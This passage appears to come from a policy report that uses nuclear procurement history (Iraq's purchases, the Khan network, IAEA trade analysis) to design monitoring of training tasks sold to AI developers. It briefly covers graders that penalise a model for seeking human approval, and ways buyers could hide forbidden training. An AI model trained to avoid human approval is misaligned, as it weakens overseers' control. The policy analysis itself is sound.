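Iraq gave centrifuges a lower priority, but its purchases for them were easier to trace. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) describes a plan to buy components for 50 machines in Europe, equipment to make more in Iraq, and materials for a few thousand machines. Iraqi buyers liked to give a supplier legal, very profitable work first and ask for questionable items later. H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people with sales of about 1 million marks in 1984, won a contract worth 27.4 million marks in 1987 for machines to make missile tubes. When the banks refused H&H a loan, Iraq lent it the money in return for half the company for ten years. H&H later agreed to provide a machine for making centrifuge rotors from maraging steel.

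H&H also introduced the Iraqis to German centrifuge specialists, including Karl Heinz Schaab. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, Schaab's friend and former colleague Bruno Stemmler had told him early in 1989 about a centrifuge project at the University of Baghdad. Schaab recalled in exportcontrols.info's *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s* that he saw a chance of better-paid work for his employees. When an Iraqi delegation visited his company, he showed them a highly sensitive carbon-fibre rotor.

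Some of the most useful purchases involved no equipment. In 1989, 22 members of Iraq's centrifuge programme took a course at the German firm Interatom, which built centrifuge cascades for the European enrichment company Urenco. They wanted to learn about vacuums at the pressures inside a centrifuge. To hide this, they asked for training at much lower pressures, which they knew Interatom could not offer, then pretended to settle for the range they wanted. One of them got into a cascade hall and copied the layout of its pipes and valves. An Interatom official became suspicious but raised it with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

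Iraq also bought companies outright. In October 1987 a firm under secret Iraqi control acquired a leading British toolmaker and renamed it Matrix Churchill. exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group* names Iraq's procurement chief, Safa al Habobi, as the company's chairman. The company applied for export licences for machine tools, declaring civilian uses for equipment that in several cases was used to make shells and rockets. In 1989 and early 1990 its own workshops made more than 600 centrifuge components from Iraqi drawings.

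Much of the money came from the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), an Italian state-owned bank. Between February 1988 and April 1989, the branch signed $2.16 billion in loans to Iraq for industrial goods, according to exportcontrols.info's *BNL*. Headquarters had authorised $150 million, mostly for farm products. Many of the purchases were civilian, but others went to weapons programmes. The branch paid about $800 million directly to exporters through letters of credit, which are bank promises to pay a seller who presents documents such as shipping papers. It sent another $800 million to Iraqi accounts, with little or no paperwork showing what Iraq bought.

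### What came out before the war and after it

US officials investigating bank fraud raided BNL's Atlanta branch in August 1989, after employees gave them inside information. BNL stopped honouring many of its letters of credit, but in January 1990 it reached an agreement with Iraq that released the last $600 million.

A second warning came from a seller. CSI Technologies, a Californian company, had sold Iraq capacitors (devices that store electrical energy) for years. In 1988 its president, Jerold Kowalsky, received an order with specifications that in his view fitted only the detonator of a nuclear bomb. His company had made such parts for the US defence industry since 1969. He called US Customs and the CIA, and an 18-month undercover operation followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990). The contract was worth $10,490. On 28 March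 1990, customs officers at Heathrow seized the shipment, labelled as air-conditioning parts, on its way to Baghdad.

Even this evidence was disputed. Iraq's foreign ministry said in a statement published by the IAEA that the capacitors were for a laser. The next day the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, told Parliament that the specification suggested a nuclear trigger, but that this did not mean Iraq had all the other pieces (Hansard, 1990). A jury convicted two people from Euromac, the British company that acted as middleman. Their lawyers then argued that the devices could have played no part in the nuclear programme that inspectors had found (The Independent, *Triggers 'not vital to Iraq'*, 1993). The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions on the narrower ground that the prosecution had based its case on a nuclear purpose, but the judge had let the jury convict for any military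 purpose (The Independent, *Law Report*, 1994).

Officials also had information that they did not act on. Two senior people at Matrix Churchill were passing details of the Iraqi work to British intelligence, and the government licensed most of the exports anyway, partly to protect these sources and partly to avoid losing business to other European countries. A prosecution of company officials collapsed in November 1992, when the defence showed that the government had known the true purpose. In the United States, the State Department warned nine countries in February 1990 that Iraq's Nassr Establishment wanted glass-fibre and carbon-fibre technology for missiles and enrichment. A few months later the Commerce Department decided that no licence was needed for a glass-fibre plant that Nassr had ordered, which was by then in another military company's name. Between 1985 and 1990 the department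 licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, though only about $500 million of the goods arrived.

None of this exposed EMIS. In May 1991 the first inspectors at Tarmiya noticed that its largest building had far more electrical power than a centrifuge or missile plant would need, and a defector then described a huge EMIS project. On 28 June inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying magnet parts, while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes. In September a team found the procurement files in central Baghdad and brought some 70,000 pages to Vienna, and years of checking Iraq's account against suppliers' records followed. (The UN also began monitoring Iraq's imports.)

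The centrifuge purchases included aluminium for 2,500 casings and iron cores for 10,000 motors. The inspectors could judge a machine's purpose more easily when it came with custom attachments, such as one for holding rotor tubes in an electron-beam welder. In a report that Davis and Kay quote, the inspectors concluded that "the application-specific fixtures remove most doubt as to the intended uses".

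### How a catch-all works

An ordinary export control depends on what the item is, while a catch-all control depends on its end use and end user, so it can apply to any item, including unlisted ones. Nilsson (2000), a US Commerce Department analyst, put unlisted items at over 95 per cent of US exports in the talk *"Catch All" Controls*.

This kind of rule existed before the Iraqi affair, which spread it. Nilsson explains that the United States had applied a catch-all to nuclear end uses since the early 1980s. On 13 December 1990 the White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the requirement to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. The European Union adopted a catch-all in its first common dual-use regulation, in 1994. The 33 countries of the Missile Technology Control Regime added one to their guidelines in 2003, according to the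 regime's *Press Statement September 26, 2003* (2003), and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004.

These dates mean that Universal Voltronics sold its power supplies when its own country already had a nuclear catch-all in force. The rule failed to stop the sale because the company had a plausible letter and no reason to think of calutrons, whereas Kowalsky recognised his order because he made the real thing. A catch-all is therefore only as effective as sellers are at recognising the forbidden use.

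The rule can apply when the seller knows of the forbidden use, when the seller suspects it, or when the government notifies the seller. US regulations count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so the rule can apply to a seller who has no proof. The EU's regulation requires exporters who are aware of a weapons use to notify the authorities, and member states may extend this duty to exporters with grounds for suspicion. The government may notify a seller by letter or by publishing the buyer's name. Nilsson says that the US government developed this last procedure because exporters complained that they did not know which customers were of concern.

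Sellers must not deliberately avoid learning what a purchase is for. US officials call this self-blinding and publish lists of red flags that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. Nilsson gives the example of a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. The Yugoslav company that built Tarmiya seems to have had a policy of not asking what its clients' buildings were for, which is the kind of behavior the ban is meant to prevent. Its Iraqi client had told it that the site would make heavy military equipment.

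A catch-all can also cover services, since a person can help a weapons programme without shipping anything, as the Interatom course showed. The American version covers people as well as goods. President Bush described it in 1991 as applying to the activities of US citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapon programme (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991)). It applies regardless of where any goods involved come from. A 2018 law extended these controls on people to foreign military intelligence services (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021)). The EU also controls technical assistance for weapons uses, but only when it relates to items on its dual-use list. A task-writing service would therefore escape the EU rule unless the EU first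 listed training tasks.

### What exporters objected to

Exporters fought the American rule in the early 1990s. Their arguments appear in *Reducing the Burdens on Industry*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1994 report to Congress, *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy*. Exporters complained that almost all of them would need a costly programme for investigating customers, and would in effect be doing intelligence work for the government. Defenders replied that the stricter "reason to know" standard had long applied to nuclear exports, and that courts had generally not allowed unreasonable readings of it.

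Exporters also argued that the rule mainly burdened careful companies. Criminal firms would never apply for a licence, and many honest ones had not heard of the rule, so companies that complied lost sales to those that did not. The government had made this worse by warning some exporters about a bad customer and leaving others free to sell to it. Commerce Department officials admitted the problem and promised to improve. Publishing every suspect's name would be fairer to sellers, but it could reveal how the government got its information, and a front company can change its name.

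The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that a determined buyer will go to an uncontrolled supplier in another country. Defenders of catch-all controls answered that a government may not want its own citizens to help build a bomb even if somebody else will, and that a seller who realises what a customer is doing should report it even if refusing the order would change nothing. *Reducing the Burdens on Industry* gives the example of a military research establishment that buys parts suitable for calutrons. Without a catch-all, the seller could work out what the parts were for and feel no obligation to tell anyone.

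A supplier may help a monitor more by reporting a suspicious order than by just refusing it. If Kowalsky had only turned down the $10,490 order, Iraq would have tried another company. Because he reported it, investigators watched the buyers for 18 months.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied catch-all controls to AI training in a policy statement (BIS 2025). The bureau found that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses in Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China.

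The main condition is knowledge that the AI model will be for such an end use or end user. With that knowledge, the listed activities "may trigger a license requirement." Training a Chinese company's model does not meet the condition by itself.

BIS then describes three activities:

- exporting advanced chips, or equipment containing them, to anyone, including a cloud provider, with knowledge that the provider will use them to train models for parties with headquarters in those countries;
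- transferring chips that a provider already holds, including a change in who uses them or for what, with the same knowledge;
- providing "any 'support'", or performing "any contract, service, or employment", as a US person who knows that this will be used for, or may assist, training models for those parties.

Only the last of these activities could reach training data, because it does not require the US person to handle a chip. A US person can be a citizen living abroad, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. The phrase "may assist" is broad. A footnote defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Reinforcement learning seems to fit this definition, although BIS does not mention tasks, environments or data vendors.

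The remaining clauses deal with enforcement. Anyone who goes ahead without a required authorisation risks civil or criminal penalties. BIS can restrict what others may export to foreign parties by putting them on its Entity List, even if they have broken no US rule. According to an inset, parties may not proceed when they know a violation has occurred or is about to, and exporters may not "self-blind".

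Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, divides the test into two steps. The company first asks whether its chips or support would help train a model for a customer in one of the countries. If so, it has a red flag to investigate. It then asks whether, given that red flag, it knows that the model is for weapons or military intelligence. The law firm warns that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to act.

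BIS issued the statement as guidance, not as a regulation. WilmerHale, another law firm, argues in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) that it still matters because it gives the industry "knowledge" that can trigger the licensing rules already in force. BIS can replace guidance quickly, and the Commerce Department has since added rules on remote access to chips, so a vendor should confirm that the statement still applies before relying on it.

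### What a task vendor would have to know

The table uses the example of an American vendor that sells office tasks to a company in Singapore. It lists the facts that determine whether the vendor needs a licence under the May 2025 statement, and the fact that would matter under a tools-only rule. The middle column is an estimate of what such a vendor would normally see.

| Fact to establish | What the vendor probably sees | How a buyer could hide it |
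| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer is acting for a company based in China | The contract, the payer and perhaps the staff who review the tasks | Order through a reseller or subsidiary |
| The tasks are for training | The size of the order and the requests for new, harder tasks | Say that they are for testing |
| The model is for weapons or military intelligence | Very little, unless the subject of the tasks reveals it | Order general coding or office tasks |
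| The model will be an autonomous general agent | The length, tools and subjects of its own tasks | Divide the work among vendors |

The vendor can ask who owns the buyer and where the tasks will go, and a refusal to answer is a red flag. The end use is much harder to investigate. A Chinese company training a model for a military intelligence unit could use the same spreadsheet tasks as everyone else, and the vendor would have no more reason for suspicion than Universal Voltronics did. The vendor might notice a military use if the tasks involved designing a warhead or analyzing reconnaissance images.

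Task vendors understand how their customers train models, which gives them an advantage over most of Iraq's suppliers. A vendor that checks whether its tasks are too easy or too hard for a customer's model may learn a good deal about what that model can do. But few training tasks have specifications that fit only a forbidden agent, whereas Kowalsky could tell what his product was for from its specifications alone.

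One candidate is a grader that takes away credit whenever the model stops to get a person's approval. Ordering one is a little like ordering the welder with a fitting for rotor tubes, because the buyer has asked for a feature that trains the model to work alone. It is weaker evidence, however, because a company making a legitimate coding assistant also wants fewer pointless questions and might order the same grader. The request would deserve a follow-up question from the vendor, and perhaps a report to the monitor if the same buyer also wanted tasks lasting several days.

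"Agent" is usually harder to define than "weapon". Engineers can describe what a bomb detonator does, although the Heathrow case shows that lawyers can still argue about a capacitor. Autonomy and generality are matters of degree, and they depend on what the developer does after the sale. The developer may not have decided whether it is building a tool or an agent. A court would struggle to convict a vendor of knowing what its customer was building if the customer had not decided, so a tools-only rule would need a written definition of the forbidden agent before a catch-all could support it.

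Official notice avoids part of this problem, because the vendor does not have to judge the end use. The monitor would tell vendors that a particular buyer was under suspicion, and they would then need permission to sell to it. Notifying the four companies that hold most of the US market would cover a large share of sales, but it would be less effective for small firms such as Halluminate unless the monitor tracked them too. The monitor would also need to know which buyers to name, and a developer that expected to be named would place its orders through someone else.

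## Tracing a supply network through its middlemen

Nuclear buyers who expect a refusal usually order through middlemen. The best-documented such network belonged to Abdul Qadeer (A.Q.) Khan, the engineer who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He set it up in the 1970s to buy for Pakistan, and from the mid-1980s he also used it to sell. Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but governments did not break up the network until the winter of 2003–04.

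### From buying to selling

Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company involved in building an enrichment plant, and by 1976 he had taken centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his 2007 testimony to the US Congress, Albright said Khan was the first to realise that a country could buy the means to make nuclear weapons piece by piece from Western suppliers.

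Pakistan deployed two centrifuge models in large numbers, the P1, which has an aluminium rotor, and the faster P2, which has one of maraging steel. When Pakistan moved to the P2, Khan had surplus P1s to sell. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), date his first major sale to 1987, when Iran received centrifuge assistance. About 500 P1s followed in the mid-1990s, enough to make roughly a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged the shipping of two containers of used machines. According to a press release from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir later told Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash for them, delivered in two briefcases.

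In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a middleman acting for Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the offer came to nothing. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they said never came. North Korea received centrifuge designs, a few machines and lists of suppliers, though details of that sale are sparse.

Libya, the most ambitious customer, ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges. Each P2 has about 100 different components, so the network had to find around a million parts.

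### Parts made to order

The network chose to make the parts for Libya outside Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein describe about half a dozen key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, each picked for the component it could make. A workshop imported the metal and equipment, made its part and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate. The network repackaged the goods there and sent them on to Libya. Dubai's free-trade zone had few meaningful controls, and most of the items inspectors found in Libya had passed through the city, some more than once.

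Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), near Kuala Lumpur, is the best-known workshop. It had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for cars and the oil industry. In 2001 Tahir offered it an order worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time, for what the staff believed were oil and gas parts. He sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to set up the machines. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the workers finished a component and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this.

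SCOPE bought its raw material, 300 tonnes of aluminium, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. The alloys, grades 6061 and 6082, have a strength of roughly 300 megapascals, well below the dual-use list's threshold of 460, so the metal was not controlled. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to a Dubai trading company. Police found no document connecting the factory to Libya.

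Malaysian nuclear experts later could not positively identify the parts as centrifuge components from photographs. They wrote that nobody could do so without knowing much more about the assembly. The police cleared SCOPE, though their account calls for a little caution because the prime minister's son had a stake in the parent company. Albright and Hinderstein also describe the owners as seemingly unaware of what they were making.

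Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets. In South Africa, the company Tradefin built the equipment for feeding uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges and drawing it out. Tradefin also tried and failed to make P2 rotors, the hardest component to produce.

### Documents and training

Libya also ordered a machine shop, code-named Workshop 1001, to make spare parts and additional centrifuges. Most of the shop's equipment came from Europe through Dubai, and some was not on the dual-use list. According to Tahir, the British businessman Peter Griffin supplied a lathe and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to take courses in Spain on using it. Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* cites Japanese reports that a precision measuring instrument sold to SCOPE in 2001 had turned up at a Libyan nuclear site.

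In late 2001 or early 2002, the Khan network gave Libya drawings for 95 to 97 per cent of an implosion bomb, apparently a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, write that the drawings were detailed enough for Libya to make most of the components with high confidence that they would work. They regard the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals as the key to its success. Much of the library was electronic, which the IAEA found especially worrying. Even after inspectors remove a country's centrifuges, they have no way to confirm that they have removed every copy of a file.

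### How far Libya got

These figures come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008).

| Item | Ordered or discussed | Position when Libya gave up the programme in December 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 centrifuges | 20 assembled, with parts for 200 more | Arrived from 1997; one machine tested successfully by October 2000; no cascade finished |
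| P2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two sample machines and large numbers of parts, but no rotating parts for the main order |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes discussed | About 2 tonnes |
| Machine shop | Complete workshop | Extensive equipment |
| Bomb design | Full documentation | Most of the drawings; no sign that anyone had worked on them |

Libya was a long way from a bomb. If 500 P1s make a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium in a year, 220 would take about nine years to make enough for one. Two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, if made from natural uranium, would yield only about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade material, much less than a weapon needs. One of the two sample P2s lacked the coating that protects the machine from the corrosive gas. But the full P2 plant could have made about 250 kilograms a year, enough for more than ten bombs. Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that the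 network could have had it assembled in another four or five years.

US intelligence had been more alarmed. In 2001 it estimated that Libya could have a weapon as early as 2007, after estimating 2015 two years earlier. The *Case Study* on Libya (2005) by the US commission that reviewed the intelligence found that the agencies knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought but knew much less about what Libya could do with it.

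### How governments exposed the network

Governments had leads on Khan's network for years. In the late 1980s Khan and his colleagues published journal articles containing centrifuge information that Western governments kept classified. By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran. In 1995 UN inspectors found the Iraqi memos about Khan's offer at the farm of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected. Pakistan's government denied that Khan had made the offer.

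Around 2000, American and British intelligence got inside the network. By April 2000, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had evidence linking Khan to enrichment equipment for a customer it thought was Libya. By March 2002, it knew that he had his own production in Malaysia and was running the network through associates in Dubai. Officials delayed acting so the agencies could learn more about his other customers. James Lawler, a former CIA officer, says in ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025) that no more than ten people at headquarters worked on the operation full time. The CIA also set up companies that posed as suppliers to sell sabotaged equipment to nuclear programmes. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, who all worked for Khan's network,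 turned on it in 2003 and helped the CIA.

Inspectors found a separate lead to the network in February 2003, when the IAEA saw Iran's centrifuges for the first time and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes.

On 4 October 2003, Italian officials removed five containers from the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya, after intelligence agencies had it diverted to the port of Taranto. Lawler recalls "hundreds of thousands" of components, but the items listed by the Malaysian police total about 25,400. The wooden boxes carried SCOPE's logo, and in November the CIA and Britain's MI6 asked Malaysian police to investigate.

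Even this operation missed some of the goods. Parts from Turkey on the same ship reached Libya. Tahir told police that a consignment of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators he sent two weeks after the seizure also got through.

American negotiators showed Libyan officials what they had seized, and Libya renounced its programme on 19 December. The US commission called the seizure a critical factor in that decision, though it thought Libya's lack of progress might also have contributed. Libya then gave inspectors equipment, documents and details of its payments, but its first account left out a 1984 meeting with Khan and a deal with him around 1990. The IAEA learned of these contacts from members of the network in 2007.

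In Albright and Hinderstein's accounts, these discoveries came from agents, informers, inspectors, a defector's papers and a seizure that the agents had made possible. None began with an export licence application. Licensing did affect the network: as governments became more alert, it moved its manufacturing to places that attracted less suspicion, such as Malaysia. But licensing officers looked for particular goods and declared end users, while the network handled mostly unlisted goods and false end users.

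### Few convictions

Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, after US Secretary of State Colin Powell warned President Musharraf that Washington was about to publish what it knew. Khan confessed to selling to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and said he had acted alone. Pakistan gave him a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest. It prosecuted nobody and let the IAEA question him only in writing.

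Malaysia detained Tahir in May 2004 under a security law that allowed it to hold him without trial, and had released him by June 2008. In Switzerland, the Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to breaking export laws. UPI (2012) reports that Urs received 50 months and Marco 41, both of which they had already served, while their father received a suspended sentence. Albright and Rietz write that the judges accepted the plea bargain reluctantly. Harrell (2011), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, had already found that no one associated with the network was still in prison. A South African diplomat told Albright that the network had operated in 30 to 40 countries, few of which had started prosecutions.

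The journalist Gordon Corera cites an estimate that at least two-thirds of the network broke no law, according to a book review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2006). Malaysia had no law controlling the parts SCOPE made.

Prosecuting people who had knowingly taken part was also difficult. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Next steps to stop an illicit trade*, give three reasons besides weak laws: prosecutors could not produce some of the evidence in court, countries shared evidence poorly, and some governments lacked commitment. Albright and Hinderstein add that the early publicity about the BBC China may have given the network's members time to destroy records. After Libya's announcement, Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer, two of the accused in South Africa, exchanged text messages, one of which read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", according to Arms Control Wonk's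 *Urs Tinner* (2006).

### Why it lasted so long

Bunn and colleagues identify eight categories of failures that allowed the network to keep operating, five of which matter most for any monitor.

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment plant. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and the Reagan administration pushed through $3.2 billion in aid with a six-year waiver of the nuclear sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. Albright and Hinderstein argue that Washington too often put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan, even when it had evidence of his dealings with Iran and Iraq. Pakistan's leaders denied everything, and they had reason to fear that a crackdown would disrupt their weapons programme, since Khan ran an essential part of it.

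Intelligence analysts saw Khan as a buyer. "We were very slow", Lawler says, because his colleagues had not imagined that Khan would start supplying other countries.

South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so companies there could receive goods from other members with almost no checks on the end use. Both countries failed to stop workshops from making centrifuge parts. Albright and Hinderstein call this one of the most embarrassing parts of the scandal. Malaysia was outside the group, and neither its government nor its companies were prepared for orders for such parts.

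Few companies had strong internal controls. Gotthard Lerch, whom Malaysian police named as a middleman, had worked for the German vacuum firm Leybold Heraeus, and a company has little control over how former employees use their knowledge. Albright said in 2007 that trading companies could still exploit a major loophole by giving a believable false purpose to buy dual-use goods, then passing them on without the manufacturer's knowledge.

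The light sentences gave future middlemen little to fear. Many members of the network spent some time in jail, but Bunn and colleagues note that most were free and rich by 2018.

### Success or failure

The US commission called the work on Libya "for the most part, an Intelligence Community success story". A few officers penetrated a secretive organisation, followed its shipments across several countries, and helped end a weapons programme without a war. Inspectors in Libya found the officers' information largely correct.

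Albright, Brannan and Stricker argue in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that too many successes against illicit nuclear trade have depended on the last line of defence (military attacks, interdictions and specialised intelligence operations). They say trade controls and alert companies should have caught the buyers earlier. The commission itself doubted that the agencies were well placed to repeat what they had done.

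Waiting until 2003 to act against the network did little harm in Libya's case, because Libya lost its programme before it had a single rotor for the main plant. But Iran had received its machines and drawings by the mid-1990s, before the intelligence operation got going, and Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without them. Monitoring that depends on penetrating a network may therefore come too late to stop the first customers from getting what they need.

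### Where a purchase of training tasks would show

Bunn and colleagues draw the nuclear supply chain as a series of points where someone could notice a sale. The table simplifies these points and applies them to a developer that secretly buys tasks to train a forbidden agent.

| Point | What was visible in the Khan case | What a monitor could see of a task purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | An order for one kind of part, with a false purpose | The contract and the tasks themselves |
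| Broker | Tahir arranging manufacture and shipping | The reseller, consultancy or subsidiary that signs the contract |
| Bank | Payments to the network and its workshops | Payments to the vendor and from the vendor to its task writers |
| Port | Goods changing hands in Dubai | Nothing |
| Cargo | Boxes of parts with the maker's logo | Nothing to seize |
| Customer | Libya's stores, sites and records | The developer's staff, files and models |

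Without a port or physical cargo, a monitor tracking training data is at a great disadvantage. The BBC China seizure kept parts from reaching Libya, gave negotiators evidence to show Libyan officials, and led police to the factory. A monitor cannot take back a file that a buyer has already downloaded. Some cloud companies might have a record of who opened the file, but the monitor would need to know which account to ask about.

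The file could still be better evidence than the cargo. A monitor with legal authority could get an exact copy from the vendor without alerting the buyer. Anyone who reads a task can see what work it involves and roughly how long it takes, whereas Malaysia's experts could not tell what SCOPE's parts were for.

The people who write the tasks may know very little about the customer. Engineers who worked for Libya through a different intermediary, outside Khan's network, were in a similar position. In 1986 their company designed four nuclear facilities, including a small plant for separating plutonium. About twenty years later, inspectors found the engineers by tracing the designs back to the companies involved. The engineers told the IAEA they had known that the work was secret and that the buildings were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. Inspectors could trace AI tasks faster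 if vendors had to keep records of who wrote each set and who paid for it.

Brokers are probably the most useful people to watch, because one broker can lead a monitor to many deals. Tahir connected the Malaysian factory, the Swiss consultant, the Dubai traders and customers in two countries. A monitor could also look for buyers with no use for what they buy. A Dubai trading company does not need thousands of centrifuge casings, and a small consultancy without computing power or machine-learning staff does not need hundreds of three-day research tasks. Bank records could support the suspicion if they showed that the consultancy received money from an AI developer and soon after paid a similar amount to a vendor.

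Albright said that refusing all business with trading companies was probably the only step that would close the nuclear loophole, and that few manufacturers were willing to take it. Refusing would be easier for task vendors, because many young environment companies have only a few customers and deal with them directly, while metal and machine parts routinely pass through traders. A tools-only rule could require vendors to sell only to the company that will train the model. A buyer could still lie about who it was, but an honest vendor would have a clear reason to turn down an intermediary.

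Bank payments are less useful for detecting purchases of training tasks than for detecting purchases of centrifuges. A transfer from a software company to a data company looks like ordinary business, whereas a transfer from a Libyan agency to a machine shop at least gives a monitor reason to ask questions. Payments become more useful once a monitor suspects somebody, which is how the IAEA used Libya's payment records.

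The people involved remain a source of evidence, and in the Khan case they were the most important one. SCOPE's workers could not have reported the scheme, because they believed they were making oil and gas parts. Meyer, who ran Tradefin, admitted to prosecutors that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant. The Tinners knew too, and were more useful to the CIA than any record of their purchases. At an AI developer, the people who would know are the researchers who choose the tasks and check whether the model is learning from them. They would also be breaking the rule, so few would come forward without some protection from prosecution. The monitor would have to decide in advance how much protection to offer, and accept that some of the guiltiest people might go free.

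## Collecting reports and matching them

Nearly everyone who dealt with the Khan network saw only a single order, shipment or payment. In November 2004, eleven months after Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA set up a unit to piece such fragments together. The unit depends on what governments choose to tell it. The UN Security Council has tried stricter arrangements for Iraq, where it required both buyer and seller to give notice of each sale, and for Iran, where it required advance approval of each sale.

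### Reports that governments volunteer

The Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which Tarvainen headed, brings together everything the IAEA learns about procurement networks. Its analysts follow known networks, look for unknown ones, and keep the agency's records of past cases. In 2006 the agency began asking governments for information they had no duty to give, and by the end of 2007 it had contacted some 20 states. By 2009 several were reporting exports they had refused to license and enquiries that companies had received but not filled.

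A refused order can be better evidence than a completed sale, because most sales of a vacuum pump are innocent, while a refusal usually means that someone who knows the product or the buyer thought something was wrong. Nothing crosses a border when a company refuses an order, so the company's own report may be the only trace. The buyer also still needs the item. If makers of the same bearing in three countries each turn away an unknown trading company, each maker has seen only one odd email, but an office that receives all three reports knows what somebody is short of and can warn a fourth maker.

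Reports of refused sales come only from alert sellers, so a buyer who goes first to a careless seller won't appear in them.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse a sale, but in 2009 the IAEA did not receive this information regularly. Its staff had proposed that the agency's board ask all IAEA member states to volunteer data on exports, refusals and enquiries, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on any recommendation.

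Governments can also stop reporting for political reasons. Iran Watch's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* describes a UN panel's finding that states were reporting far fewer Iranian attempts to buy forbidden goods. The panel suggested that Iran might have been buying less, or that some governments might have kept quiet to protect the negotiations then under way. It was impossible to tell which was true from voluntary reports alone.

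Companies also need a reason to report. Dorawa and Wallace (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls*, interviewed six specialists who had trained foreign governments and firms. Some states give companies that attend training events quicker access to licensing officials, and companies also fear fines and bad publicity. An AI task vendor would gain little from quicker access, because it seldom needs a licence. A young environment company with one to three customers might lose a third of its revenue, or all of it, by reporting one of them.

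### An analyst's working day

The IAEA's trade analysts also look for purchases that nobody has reported. Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, follows Malin Ardhammar, who often starts by asking whether a country has traded any goods relevant to safeguards. She collects the state's own declarations, industry websites, and trade records such as the UN's Comtrade database. In the afternoon she compares them on four points:

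- the quantities and types of material and equipment;
- the dates and places of the transactions;
- the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients;
- the descriptions of nuclear activities and facilities.

Analysts regularly review some goods, such as uranium and reactor parts, and look into others, such as carbon fibre and pressure transducers, case by case. If a shipment appears in a supplier country's records but not in the recipient's declaration, the agency can write to the recipient's government or send inspectors. Many discrepancies have ordinary explanations, so the analyst's main skill is choosing which to pursue.

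Trade databases depend on the customs code that importers and exporters write on their forms. The Harmonized System, which customs offices worldwide use, sorts all goods into only about 5,000 groups. Pressure transducers good enough for a centrifuge plant share code 9026.20 with ordinary instruments for measuring the pressure of liquids and gases, as Versino, Cojazzi and Contini show in *Understanding nuclear trade*. The researchers, who work for the European Commission, built a program that links control lists to customs codes, and the IAEA's trade unit adopted it.

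The researchers also used price to narrow the search. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000 each, more than ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated ones. The researchers took two years of world exports to one unnamed country under the code and kept only the records with an average price between $800 and $1,200. An analyst could then ask about these records, which might show controlled transducers. The method works best for small shipments, because an average over a large one can hide a few expensive items among many cheap ones.

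### Two notices for every sale to Iraq

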